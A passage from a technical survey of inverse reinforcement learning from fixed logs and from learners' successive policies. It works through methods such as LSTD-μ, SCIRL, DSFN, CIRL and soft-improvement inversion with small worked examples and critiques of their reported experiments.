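| (2, stay), ends in 2 | stay | μ(2, stay) = 1 + 0.9 μ(2, stay) | 10 |
| (2, move), ends in 1 | move | μ(2, move) = 1 + 0.9 μ(1, move) | 9.1 |

The third equation has only one unknown, so we can solve it first to get 10 and then use that to find the other values. We can calculate from the log what the candidate policy would achieve, even if the coin-tossing robot never follows it.

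If the transition (2, stay) is deleted from the log, its row in A becomes all zeros, so A has no inverse. Three equations remain for four unknowns. If c stands for μ(2, stay), they give μ(1, move) = 0.9c, μ(1, stay) = 0.81c and μ(2, move) = 1 + 0.81c. Every value of c satisfies them. The correct value is 10, but 0 and 1,000 fit the log equally well, and adding more copies of the other three transitions would not determine c.

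The software may not report an error, because A + λI has an inverse. Using that inverse sets c to 0, so the candidate policy appears to spend no time in the dock. If the observer then searches the same log for the best policy when the dock is rewarded, staying in the dock looks worthless and leaving it brings in at least 1. With a small λ, the search can therefore settle on a policy that moves the robot back and forth between the rooms forever. This policy earns 4.74, which is less than the best policy's 9, even though the log contains everything needed to evaluate it.

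Basis functions that several state-action pairs share can supply the missing pair's value. Suppose we use a constant, an indicator for being in the dock, and an indicator for actions that end in the dock. The three remaining transitions determine the three coefficients, which are 8.1, 1 and 0.9, and these add up to exactly 10 for the missing pair. If we drop the last function, the solution is still unique but wrong, at 3.1 for the workshop and 3.8 for the dock. Some of that error arises because the remaining functions have the same values for staying and moving, so even the full log would give only 4.5 and 5.5. The matrix is invertible with or without the last function, so invertibility is no evidence that the log was adequate.

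### The batch loop and a pendulum

To find the best policy for each new reward, Klein uses Lagoudakis and Parr's least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), which also works from a log. LSPI estimates the current policy's action values by LSTD, switches to the highest-valued action in every state, and repeats. In each round, the batch loop labels every transition in the log with its reward under the current weights, runs LSPI on the labeled log to get a candidate policy, and runs LSTD-μ on the same log to estimate the candidate's feature expectations. The rest of the loop is unchanged.

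Klein assumes two logs, one of the expert's demonstration and one of more exploratory behavior. The second might come from randomly disturbing the expert or from asking the expert to behave badly on purpose.

The test was to balance an inverted pendulum. The expert was a policy that LSPI had learned from a reward of zero except for a penalty when the pendulum fell. It supplied 100 samples, or ten seconds of demonstration. The exploratory log came from a random policy that started near the upright position and restarted whenever the pendulum fell. Klein varied the size of this log and repeated the experiment 100 times. For comparison, a second version of the loop estimated each candidate's feature expectations in a simulator, using enough runs to make the error negligible.

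Both versions failed when the random log was small and learned to keep the pendulum up once the log was large enough. Klein concludes that LSPI needs more data than LSTD-μ, so a log good enough to find a policy is also good enough to evaluate one. This is decent evidence for the estimator on a small problem, but the log was favourable. Klein remarks that the random policy's data was representative of the pendulum's dynamics, so a log with gaps in its coverage would have been a harder test. Klein also measured success by how long the pendulum stayed up, so the result shows that the learned reward was useful, but not that it matched the true one.

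The theory has a similar gap. Klein carries over an error bound that Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos proved for LSTD. With N recorded transitions and probability at least 1 − δ, the error at the recorded samples is at most the error from what the basis functions can't represent plus a term of order √(p ln(pk/δ)/N). A second bound extends to states outside the sample, but only if the data come from the policy being evaluated, after it has settled into its long-run behaviour. This bound suits an estimate of the expert's own feature expectations, but it doesn't cover evaluating a candidate policy on data from a different policy, which the loop requires in every round.

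### Skipping the search for policies

If finding policies uses up the data, it would help to avoid finding them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) does this with an algorithm called SCIRL. When the reward is w·φ(s, a), the expert's action values are w·μ_E(s, a), where μ_E(s, a) are the feature expectations of taking a in s and then following the expert. An optimal expert always takes the action with the highest value. The observer can therefore train a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state, using w·μ_E(s, a) as the score for each action. The learned weights w then define the reward.

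In the two-room example, with one feature for being in the dock and one for moving, the expert's feature expectations in the workshop are (9, 1) for moving and (8.1, 0.9) for staying. In the dock they are (10, 0) for staying and (9.1, 1.9) for moving. If the dock has a weight of 1, the classifier predicts both of the expert's choices correctly for any weight on moving between −9 and 0.47. As before, many rewards fit the same choices, and the training rule determines which one the classifier learns. Klein and colleagues prove that the expert's policy is nearly optimal for the reward their method returns, which doesn't guarantee that it is the true reward.

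SCIRL never solves a reinforcement learning problem, but it requires an estimate of what would follow from actions the expert didn't take. LSTD-μ can provide this from an exploratory log. Klein concedes that without such a log no formally correct answer exists, and offers a heuristic that treats a wrong action as a small interruption to expert behaviour. This is reasonable when the expert can soon recover, as a driver can after a passenger nudges the wheel on an open road, but not when a single wrong action could be disastrous, as it could be beside a cliff.

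### What is allowed to be imperfect

In Klein's setting, only the exploratory log may come from bad behaviour, such as that of a random policy, a beginner or a faulty controller. This works because each transition records how the environment responded to an action, which is equally informative whether or not the action was good. Klein assumes, however, that the expert's policy is optimal for the unknown reward. If the ditherer supplied the demonstration, the batch loop would only match the ditherer's return, as the original loop did, however rich the exploratory log was.

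LSTD-μ requires no assumption about the demonstrator, since it only evaluates candidate policies. Using LSPI and LSTD-μ inside MWAL would therefore be a natural way to try to outperform a mediocre demonstrator using only recorded data. But MWAL's guarantee would then depend on estimation errors that nobody can check without running the policy.

### When the only log is the expert's

Often there is no exploratory log. In the two-room example, an expert's log contains only the action "move" in the workshop and "stay" in the dock. This log can be used to evaluate the expert's policy, but the loop usually starts with a policy unlike the expert's. For the shuttling robot, LSTD-μ with a regulariser would estimate the time in the dock as 0, when the correct value is 4.74.

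*Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) addresses this case with two neural networks. The first, a deep successor feature network (DSFN), replaces the linear estimate in LSTD-μ. For each recorded transition, the training target is φ(s, a) + γμ(s′, a′), where μ(s′, a′) is the network's current estimate, averaged over the actions a′ that the candidate policy might take in s′. Training reduces the squared error against this target and stops when the error on held-out transitions is small enough. The DSFN does not need hand-picked basis functions, but it still has no data on what happens after actions the expert never took.

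The second network, which Lee and colleagues call transition-regularised imitation learning (TRIL), keeps the candidate policies close to the expert so that this matters less. It learns to predict both the expert's action in each state and the state that follows. Its action predictions serve as the first candidate policy, and its shared hidden layers supply the features for the reward. With this start, the loop usually converged in fewer than five rounds. However, there is no simulator to correct mistakes, and Lee and colleagues warn that training may diverge. In practice, they also stopped the loop when its accuracy in predicting the expert's actions changed by less than 5 per cent between rounds.

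They tested the method on three standard control tasks (driving a car out of a valley, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging up a two-link arm) with between 1 and 1,000 recorded episodes. DSFN came close to the expert's performance with about a tenth of the data the older methods needed. LSTD-μ did poorly because the expert's episodes left its equations under-determined, as in the two-room example with a missing transition.

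The harder test was treatment for sepsis in intensive care. The records came from 17,898 patients in the MIMIC-III hospital database, with 46 measurements for each four-hour period and five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Lee and colleagues measured how often the dose each method selected fell in the same range as the clinicians' dose, using patients held out of training.

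| Method | Preferred dose matches | Match among top three doses |
|---|---|---|
| TRIL alone | 80% | 91% |
| DSFN, starting from TRIL | 79% | 90% |
| LSTD-μ, starting from TRIL | 39% | 69% |
| SCIRL, starting from TRIL | 36% | 61% |
| Imitation without next-state prediction | 29% | 58% |
| Random | 20% | 49% |

LSTD-μ and SCIRL started with the same features and policy as DSFN. That policy matched the clinicians 80 per cent of the time, but the policies they finished with did so less than half as often. Bad estimates of feature expectations can therefore make a good policy much worse, as well as prevent a method from finding one. DSFN avoided this, but it did not converge on the sepsis data without TRIL.

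DSFN also didn't improve on TRIL, which learns no reward. Lee and colleagues reply that they weren't trying to recover the clinicians' policy, and that we can learn something about the clinicians' aims from a reward that leads back to that policy. The learned reward penalised doing nothing when a patient had low blood pressure, a high heart rate or a low platelet count, and favoured a high dose in those cases. Clinical experts found these patterns sensible, which is encouraging, but the patterns also describe what clinicians do, and a reward that favoured common practice would pass the same check. The method treats the clinicians as optimal, although Lee and colleagues note that clinicians don't strongly agree on the best dose.

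### Asking what would have happened

A patient's treatment depends on how the illness has developed as well as on the latest readings. Lee and colleagues use only the current state, and their features come from hidden layers that have no clinical meaning. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020) address both problems in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* with counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). They define the reward as a weighted sum of predicted outcomes, such as the tumour volume and side effects that would follow a treatment given the patient's whole history. If both weights are negative and the weight on tumour volume is larger in magnitude, the doctor is treating aggressively.

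Predicting these outcomes from records is difficult because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so a naive model may predict that the treatment makes people worse. Bica and colleagues use an existing network that corrects for this bias over time. For any recorded history, the network also predicts what would follow from an arbitrary action and adds that prediction to the history. This lets them include actions that nobody took when estimating feature expectations, and start the loop from an arbitrary policy instead of one close to the expert's.

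The method needs other assumptions instead. The records must include everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome, and at each step every action must have had some chance of being chosen. The second condition, known as positivity or overlap, is a coverage requirement. The two-room expert violates it by never staying in the workshop, and the ditherer satisfies it in the workshop but not in the dock. The method therefore needs some randomness in the demonstrations, so a demonstrator who always took the one best action would be no use.

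Bica and colleagues therefore describe the demonstrator as "attempting to optimize, without necessarily succeeding". But their algorithm is still the projection method, so it would infer that a doctor who habitually undertreats cares a great deal about side effects. That inference is acceptable for their stated purpose of describing how doctors in effect behave so that others can audit that behavior, but it would be a poor basis for training a system to treat patients better than the doctor did.

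In a simulation with 10,000 patient trajectories, the true weights were −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects. CIRL recovered the preference for avoiding side effects. A version that learned an ordinary model from histories also ranked the two weights correctly, but its weights varied much more between runs. A version that ignored histories failed. The policy from CIRL scored −2.89, compared with −3.56 for DSFN and −2.72 for the expert. CIRL also came closest to the expert in the other five settings, though the gap was sometimes wider. With equal weights and the same discount factor, CIRL scored −3.41 and the expert −2.81.

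The real data were the records of 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. CIRL matched 83.4 per cent of the doctors' decisions and DSFN matched 73.5 per cent. (DSFN's figure isn't comparable with the 79 per cent for sepsis, which concerned a different treatment with more options.) The largest weights were on temperature and white blood cell count, in line with medical guidelines. Nobody knows the doctors' true weights, so only the simulation tests whether the method recovers true weights.

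### Is the reward worth the trouble?

In *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020), who also worked on CIRL, argue against batch inverse reinforcement learning because it requires off-policy evaluation at every step, which is a hard problem with imperfect solutions. Each round estimates a policy's feature expectations with some error, uses them to choose a reward, and then searches for a policy, which introduces further error. They see little reason to keep a structure designed for collecting more information when the observer will only ever have the log.

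Jarrett and colleagues propose learning the policy directly, without estimating a reward. The simplest way to do this is behavioural cloning, which trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action in each state but ignores which states the resulting policy will lead to. Their method adds a second objective to the same network, using the network's action scores to model how often the demonstrator visits each state. It aims to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure without running the policy, and they report consistent improvements over existing batch methods in control and healthcare tasks.

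The sepsis results support the objection. Imitation alone did as well as the best reward-learning method, and two of the three reward-learning methods did far worse than the imitation policy they started from. An observer who trusts the demonstrator and only wants a policy for the same environment should probably follow this advice. The advice is less attractive when the demonstrator is mediocre, because the policy would be trained only to match the demonstrator.

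### Recent methods for poor coverage

Newer research on learning from fixed data, usually called offline reinforcement learning, states the limit more sharply. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls coverage the central challenge. If the policy that produced the log never visits a state that the best policy would visit, the log contains no information about what to do there, and no algorithm can reliably outperform the logged policy in that region.

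The log doesn't have to cover everything. *A Tutorial* (2025) distinguishes between covering all policies and covering a single one. With single-policy coverage, an algorithm can aim to do about as well as the covered policy. The danger is that it will overestimate the value of actions that rarely appear in the log and then choose them. The usual remedy is pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from the value of poorly covered actions so that the agent keeps to those the log covers well.

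Several recent methods build pessimism into reward learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains one that Zeng and colleagues published in 2023. The method first estimates the environment's transition probabilities from the recorded data. It then alternates between computing values and a policy under the current reward, with a penalty for straying from the data, and adjusting the reward to make the recorded actions more likely. The penalty is there partly because the estimated model will contain errors. Jarrett and colleagues had dismissed estimating a model from demonstrations alone, saying it was feasible only for very small or discrete problems. According to the note, the method is essentially a neural-network version of an estimator that the economists Hotz and Miller devised for dynamic choices.

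*BiCQL-ML* (2025) applies the penalty directly to the action values and uses no separate policy. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) avoids estimating transition probabilities, which earlier methods with theoretical guarantees had to estimate to ensure that their rewards satisfied the Bellman equation. It also judges success by the precision of the inferred reward, a stricter standard than matching doctors' decisions. It does so because an imprecise reward can mislead anyone who uses it to predict behaviour under changed conditions.

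Pessimism makes an agent safer but gives it no new information. In the two rooms with (2, stay) deleted, a penalty on the missing action would produce the same shuttling robot as before. When the reward is unknown, there is also a risk that the penalty will explain the expert's behaviour by itself, leaving almost nothing for the reward to explain. Suppose the log contains only the expert's actions, the observer uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and the penalty lowers the value of every unrecorded action by 5. Even with a reward of zero everywhere, the model then gives the expert's recorded choice a probability of 99.3 per cent. Any method of this kind therefore has to prevent the penalty from explaining what the reward should explain, and accuracy in predicting the expert's actions won't show whether it has succeeded.

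More varied data are a more reliable remedy. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) studies the offline problem with a second dataset from a more exploratory policy, because the expert's trajectories can't be used to estimate transitions in states the expert never reaches. Klein proposed the same arrangement, and *Reward Compatibility* makes it part of a theory of which rewards fit the demonstrations.

The other demonstrators can also supply the variety. Kim and colleagues combine logs from several sub-optimal demonstrators, with a figure for how far each may fall short of the best policy. They train one network for the reward and another for the value of each state, and penalise violations of the Bellman condition that a state's value must be at least the reward for any action there plus the discounted value of what follows. Offline, they can check this condition only for the states and actions in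 the combined log. If no demonstrator ever stayed in the dock, the condition places no limit on the reward for doing so. A weak demonstrator who tries states and actions the others don't can therefore help such a method more than another good one who repeats what they did. Accordingly, their experiments include one series in which the demonstrators' coverage grows while their quality stays fixed, and another in which both increase.

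*TROFI* (2025) learns a reward from people's rankings of recorded trajectories, uses it to label every transition in the log, and trains a policy offline on the labelled data. The method does not assume an optimal demonstrator or need to repeatedly evaluate candidate policies. But the policy is still learned from a fixed log, so a correct reward for staying in the dock would be of little use if the log contained no evidence that staying there is possible.

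## Recovering a reward from a learner's successive policies

Most methods for batch data assume that each demonstrator's behaviour stays the same throughout the recording. If the demonstrator is still learning, its policy changes, and the changes are evidence about what it is trying to achieve. Jacq and colleagues named this problem "Learning from a Learner" and illustrated it with two friends on holiday. Alice learns a traditional board game by playing against her grandfather until she can beat him. Bob shares no language with the grandfather and can only watch. The question is whether Bob can work out the aim of the game and then play better than either of them.

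In principle, an observer can recover the reward, up to shaping, from two consecutive policies if they know the rule the learner used to get from the first to the second. In practice, the observer has to guess the rule and estimate the policies from recorded behaviour.

### What the observer assumes

The observer sees a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, ..., π_K, or in practice a batch of trajectories from each, but never the reward. Assuming that each policy earns more than the last gives only inequalities. For instance, the robot's three days of improvement showed that the dock is worth more than the workshop, but not by how much.

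To learn more, the observer needs a model of how the learner improves. The simplest model is greedy improvement, in which the learner computes the action values of its current policy, then switches to the highest-valued action in every state. A greedy policy shows which action has the highest value, but not by how much. It also never explores, whereas most learning agents choose their actions partly at random. Jacq and colleagues therefore use a softer version of this step.

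### Soft policy improvement

Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), summed over the actions a.

The entropy H of a policy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it chooses between two actions with equal probability. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning adds αH to the reward at every step, which encourages the agent to vary its actions. The number α, often called the temperature, sets the weight of entropy relative to reward.

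The action values change accordingly. The soft action value of a policy π satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′) − α ln π(a′|s′)],

where s′ is the next state and π chooses the next action a′. The last term, averaged over a′, is the entropy bonus in s′. For this objective, the greedy step from π₁ no longer picks a single action. It gives

π₂(a|s) = exp(Q₁(s, a)/α) / Z(s),

where Q₁ is the soft action value under π₁, and Z(s) makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This is soft policy improvement.

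The formula has the same form as Boltzmann rationality with β = 1/α, but its action values come from the learner's previous policy, which may be very poor, rather than from an optimal policy. In both cases, the probabilities determine how much two actions differ in value as well as which is better, because the difference in their values equals α times the difference in their log-probabilities.

### Why two policies determine the reward

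The observer knows π₁ and π₂ and wants r. The proof takes three steps.

1. Take the logarithm of the improvement formula and multiply by α. This gives α ln π₂(a|s) = Q₁(s, a) + f(s), where f(s) = −α ln Z(s). The observer can calculate the left-hand side but doesn't know either term on the right.
2. Adding f(s) to the action values of π₁ gives the action values that π₁ would have under a different reward, r̄(s, a) = r(s, a) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)]. To check this, put Q₁ + f into the equation for soft action values. The left side grows by f(s) and the right side by γE[f(s′)], so the reward has to make up the difference. This is shaping, with Φ = −f.
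3. It follows that α ln π₂ is the soft action value of π₁ under r̄. Put it into the same equation and solve for r̄.

The result is

r̄(s, a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ E[KL(π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′))].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π₁/π₂) over actions drawn from π₁. It measures how much the policy changed in a state, and is zero if the policy didn't change. The formula uses only the two policies, the transition probabilities, γ and α.

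The recovered reward r̄ also has the same optimal policy as r. Adding f(s) to every action value in a state does not change the improvement step, because Z(s) cancels it. The step therefore produces the same next policy from any given policy under both rewards, so the policy it leaves unchanged, which is the optimal policy, is also the same.

### A worked example

Suppose there is one state and two actions with rewards 1 and 0, the temperature is 1 and γ = 0.9. The learner starts by choosing each action with probability 0.5. Its soft action values are 11.74 and 10.74, and both include the same 10.74 from future rewards and entropy bonuses. The values differ by 1, so the next policy chooses the actions with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269.

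The observer sees only the two policies. The logarithms of 0.731 and 0.269 are −0.313 and −1.313. The divergence between the coin toss and the new policy is 0.120, which becomes 0.108 after discounting. Adding this to each logarithm gives the recovered reward, (−0.205, −1.205). The individual values are wrong, but the difference of 1 between them is exactly right, because with a single state, shaping can only add the same constant to the rewards of both actions.

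With more than one state, shaping can rearrange the reward. Suppose that the robot with two rooms starts by tossing a coin in both, again with a temperature of 1. After one soft improvement, it heads for the dock, or stays there, with probability 0.711. The formula gives these rewards:

| State and action | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop, stay | 0 | −1.15 |
| Workshop, move | 0 | −0.25 |
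| Dock, stay | 1 | −0.25 |
| Dock, move | 1 | −1.15 |

The robot gets the true reward for being in the dock. The recovered reward is 0.9 higher for any action that ends there, whichever room the robot starts from. As with any shaping, the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only while the doors work as they did.

If the observer knows that the true reward depends only on the state, it can undo the shaping. Jacq and colleagues look for a reward g(s) and a shaping function h(s) such that r̄(s, a) = g(s) + h(s) − γE[h(s′)]. In the two rooms, every solution has g exactly 1 higher in the dock than in the workshop. Jacq and colleagues rely on *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which showed that a state-only reward can be recovered up to a constant in deterministic environments. Roughly, shared predecessors must also link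 the states to one another. The two rooms meet this condition because the robot can reach either room from the workshop.

One step by a clumsy learner fixes the difference between the rooms at 1, which is much more than the expert's policy revealed. But most of the improvement comes from the model of behaviour, not from the learning. Once a soft learner has finished learning, π₁ and π₂ are the same, the divergence is zero, and the formula reduces to α ln π, so a fully trained soft agent also reveals its reward up to shaping. The advantage of inverting a learning step is that the observer doesn't have to wait for the agent to become good, or trust that it has.

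An incorrect temperature does little harm because the recovered reward is proportional to the assumed α. An observer who assumes 0.7 when the true value is 0.3 recovers the shaped reward multiplied by 7/3. This scaling doesn't change which policies are optimal without an entropy bonus. But it makes the entropy bonus smaller relative to the reward, so an agent that later trains on this reward with the true temperature will be too deterministic.

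### Working from trajectories

A real observer has recorded actions instead of policies. Jacq and colleagues assume that the log is divided into K batches in the right order, with each batch produced by one policy. Their algorithm has four stages:

1. Fit a policy to each batch by maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions. A small entropy term keeps the fitted policies from becoming too certain, and has nothing to do with the learner's own entropy bonus.
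2. For each consecutive pair of policies, fit a function ρ_k(s) to the values of ln(π_k/π_{k+1}) at the actions recorded in batch k. Since π_k chose those actions, the best fit in each state is the divergence.
3. Fit one more policy to the last batch and use its log-probabilities as a first guess at the reward.
4. Improve the guess by regression. For each recorded transition, the formula gives a target, α ln π_{k+1}(a|s) + αγρ_k(s′). Adjust a single reward function r(s, a), and a separate shaping function f_k for each step, to minimise the squared difference between the target and r(s, a) + f_k(s) − γf_k(s′).

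The separate shaping functions are necessary because each improvement has its own Z(s). In the one-state example, the second policy is already optimal for the entropy-regularised objective, so the next improvement does not change it. The formula returns (−0.205, −1.205) for the first improvement and (−0.313, −1.313) for the second. The shaping functions can account for the difference, which is 0.108 on both actions, so a single reward explains both improvements.

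None of these four stages requires a simulator, but the observer will need an environment or a very good log to train an agent on the recovered reward. Jacq and colleagues compare this structure to SCIRL's, which also reduces reward learning to supervised problems but assumes an optimal expert.

The first guess in stage 3 is α ln π, where π is the learner's last policy. This would be the reward if the learner had finished learning. Jacq and colleagues added this guess because, in larger environments, regression from an arbitrary start got stuck on rewards that didn't generalise to unfamiliar states. The guess also makes the results harder to interpret, because it rewards imitating the last policy, and an agent that maximises it can outperform the learner even without stage 4. In the one-state example, the last policy takes the better action 73 per cent of the time, but an agent rewarded with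 the logarithms of that policy's probabilities, and with no entropy bonus, will take it every time.

The regression can only be as good as the fitted policies. Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi (2023), in *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners*, prove a bound on the resulting error. If the observer uses the recovered reward to predict the learner's next policy, and every predicted log-probability is within δ of the true one, then the recovered reward is within αδ(1 + γ) of the true reward, up to shaping. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 in the log-probabilities limits the reward error to 0.19. But a small error in the probability of a rare action can be a large error in its log-probability. If the observer puts the probability of an action at 2 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, δ is 0.69 and the bound rises to 1.3, more than the whole difference between the two rooms.

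The algorithm also assumes that the learner keeps its policy fixed while each batch is recorded. Some reinforcement learning algorithms do this, but others update after every action, and people don't learn in separate batches either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024), whose method assumes gradient updates, pools neighbouring trajectories and fits one policy to each group. Larger groups provide more data per policy but merge policies that were different.

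### Tests in a grid world

Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula in a small deterministic grid with γ = 0.96 and a temperature of 0.3. The observer knew the dynamics and both policies exactly. The first policy was uniformly random and the second was its soft improvement.

| Agent | Trained on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's first policy | – | −19.7 |
| Learner's second policy | True reward | 0.72 |
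| Observer | Recovered reward | 5.68 |
| Observer | State-only version of the recovered reward | 5.68 |
| Best possible | True reward | 5.68 |

The observer reached the best possible score after watching two policies that scored far below it, and the state-only version matched the true reward up to a small constant. Since the learner followed the assumed rule exactly, these results confirm the theorem but provide no evidence about learners that don't.

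The second test used four kinds of learner and trajectory data, with 1,000 state-action pairs recorded for each policy. Only the first learner follows soft policy improvement. The second uses soft value iteration, which updates action values without fully evaluating each policy. The third uses Q-learning, which updates them from individual transitions. The fourth has no learning rule and is a series of random blends of the uniform policy and the optimal one. In every case the observer assumed soft policy improvement with a temperature of 0.7, although the true value was 0.3.

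| Learner | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Improvements observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random blends | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

Jacq and colleagues conclude that the observer outperforms or equals the learner whatever algorithm the learner uses. "Equals" is fair for Q-learning, since the difference of 0.34 is smaller than the spread over ten runs, but after watching 50 updates the observer did no better than it would have by copying the learner. The result for random blends is more impressive because those policies violate the assumed rule completely. However, they all lean towards the optimal policy, so the observer can still infer from them which actions are good. None of the observers came close to 5.68. The wrong temperature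 may account for some of the gap, and errors in the estimated policies probably account for more.

### Tests on simulated robots

The harder tests were four standard tasks with continuous states and actions. In Reacher, a two-link arm moves its tip to a target. In HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, simulated bodies with two, one and four legs respectively learn to move forwards. The learner used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses stochastic policies and holds each one fixed while it gathers data, but isn't soft policy improvement. The observer received 2,048 state-action pairs per policy, one thirty-second of what the learner used.

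After recovering a reward, the observer cloned the learner's last recorded behaviour and trained from there with PPO for 2 million steps. Jacq and colleagues measured its score under the true reward, on a scale where 0 is the score of the first observed policy and 1 is the score of the last. For comparison, they took scores from papers on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Fu and colleagues, and DAC, which Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. Both methods learn from experts. They train a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the apprentice's, and reward the apprentice for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's.

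| Task | Learner's updates shown to the observer | Observer | AIRL | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 10 to 20 | 1.54 ± 0.11 | – | 0.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 30 to 40 | 1.40 ± 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Ant | Every fifth, 10 to 30 | 1.53 ± 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Hopper | Every fifth, 10 to 30 | −0.99 ± 0.78 | – | 0.99 |

On three of the four tasks, the observer performed much better than the learner it had watched. This is the best evidence for the method, because neither the learner's algorithm nor the size of the problem fit the theory's assumptions.

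However, the comparison with the other two methods is of very little use, because the scores are on different scales. A score of 1 means the last observed policy of a half-trained learner in the observer's column, but a near-optimal expert in the other two. Suppose a learner improves from 0 to 1,000 points before the recording stops, while an expert on the same task scores 3,000. An observer with a score of 1.5 then has 1,500 points, while an apprentice with a score of 1 has 3,000. The scales also differ at the lower end. DAC's zero is a random policy, while the AIRL figures appear to be plain ratios to the expert's score. On Ant, for instance, Fu and colleagues report 1,238.6 for AIRL and 1,537.9 for the expert, a ratio of 0.81. Jacq and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute scores differ and that they tended to stop the learner earlier. They also note that the other methods aim to imitate,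 so nobody should expect them to score much above 1.

Another concern is that Jacq and colleagues chose a different window of updates for each task. They explain that Reacher converges quickly and that Hopper and Ant give noisier trajectories. These reasons are sensible, but it is hard to tell whether a learner has converged without seeing its scores, which the observer is not supposed to have. The window also determines how good the last observed policy is, and therefore how easy it is to beat. A fixed rule for choosing the window, or results for several windows, would have been more convincing.

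It is also unclear how much the regression contributed. The algorithm spent 3,000 training steps on the first guess at the reward, which only rewards imitation, and 1,000 on the regression that uses the learner's history. Jacq and colleagues give no scores for the first guess alone, which would show whether watching the learner improve was any better than watching its last policy.

### Why Hopper may have failed

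On Hopper, the observer ended up performing far worse than the learner's first observed policy, by about as much as the learner had improved. Jacq and colleagues suggest that the cause is absorbing states, which an agent can't leave. The one-legged robot often falls over early in training, and falling ends the episode. Because the observer sees many trajectories that end on the ground, it may infer that being on the ground is rewarded. Jacq and colleagues leave testing this explanation to future work.

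Kostrikov and colleagues had analysed a related problem in methods that learn from experts. Software usually gives an agent no reward after an episode ends, so the end is implicitly worth zero. If the learned reward is positive everywhere, the agent gains by prolonging the episode, whatever it does in the meantime. If the reward is negative everywhere, the agent gains by ending the episode. In one of their tests on Hopper, an untrained classifier gave the same positive reward for every action. The agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, because staying upright is much of the task. But when a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, an always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

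The inversion formula is vulnerable to this problem because it determines the reward only up to shaping. In the one-state example, the true rewards are 1 and 0, so an agent that always takes the better action collects 10. Under the recovered reward of (−0.205, −1.205), the same behaviour earns −2.05. If the agent could also end the episode, and the observer had left this option out of the calculation, an agent trained on the recovered reward without an entropy bonus would quit at once, although quitting is the worst thing it could do under the true reward. Whether this happened in Hopper is uncertain, because its actions are continuous and the log-probabilities are therefore log-densities, which can be positive or negative.

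Kostrikov and colleagues solve the problem by adding the absorbing state to the recorded trajectories and learning a reward for it, as for any other state. DAC includes this correction and scored 0.99 on Hopper. Jacq and colleagues say that future versions of their method should address absorbing states.

### An independent test

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, re-ran the soft-improvement observer as a baseline for their own method, which assumes that the learner follows a gradient. The comparison used four types of learner in a grid world with five kinds of region, each with its own reward. The soft-improvement observer failed to recover the rewards of a policy-gradient learner. With Q-learning and soft value iteration, it needed to see more learning steps than their method did. So the claim that the learner's algorithm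 hardly matters seems too strong.

They also tried Reacher and Hopper, showing the observer updates 10 to 20 in both cases, and the soft-improvement method failed on Hopper again. The failure therefore doesn't seem to be due to the original window or code. Their own method found a useful reward for Hopper, but it had the advantage of choosing weights for two hand-picked features, the distance moved and the size of the action, while the soft-improvement observer had to train a neural network from scratch.

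Ramponi and colleagues object more generally that many algorithms, and most people, sometimes get worse before they get better. This is a fair criticism of the problem as Jacq and colleagues state it, because they assume that returns always rise. It doesn't apply to the inversion formula, whose proof uses the update rule but doesn't assume that the new policy is better. Caliskan and colleagues make this point about several agents learning at the same time. Each agent updates as if the others will go on behaving as before, so any of them may end up worse off when they all change at once, but the formula still works.

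### Several learners at once

Caliskan and colleagues study a setting in which every agent is both a learner and an observer. Their example is two self-driving cars from different companies, one of which may prioritize speed and the other safety. While the other agents hold their policies fixed, each agent can treat them as part of its environment, so the problem reduces to the one that Jacq and colleagues solved. The formula then gives an agent's reward averaged over what the others might do, again up to shaping. An observer can also test its estimate along the way by predicting the other agent's next policy and then checking the prediction.

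The experiments were small, with two agents moving around a three-by-three grid towards the same corner while trying to stay close together or far apart. When both wanted to keep their distance, the correlation between recovered and true rewards averaged 0.54. When one wanted to be close and the other didn't, it averaged 0.44. Caliskan and colleagues call such correlations high. When they compared each recovered reward with the wrong true reward, the correlations were still 0.32 and 0.40, against 0.47 and 0.55 for the right one. They attribute this to the similarity of the two rewards, which both include the distance to the corner.

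Correlation is a poor measure here because shaping can eliminate it. Across the four rows of the two-room table, the correlation between the true reward and the recovered one is exactly zero, although both have the same optimal policy. A correlation of 0.5 could therefore come from a bad estimate or from a good one altered by shaping.

### How much improvement reveals without the soft rule

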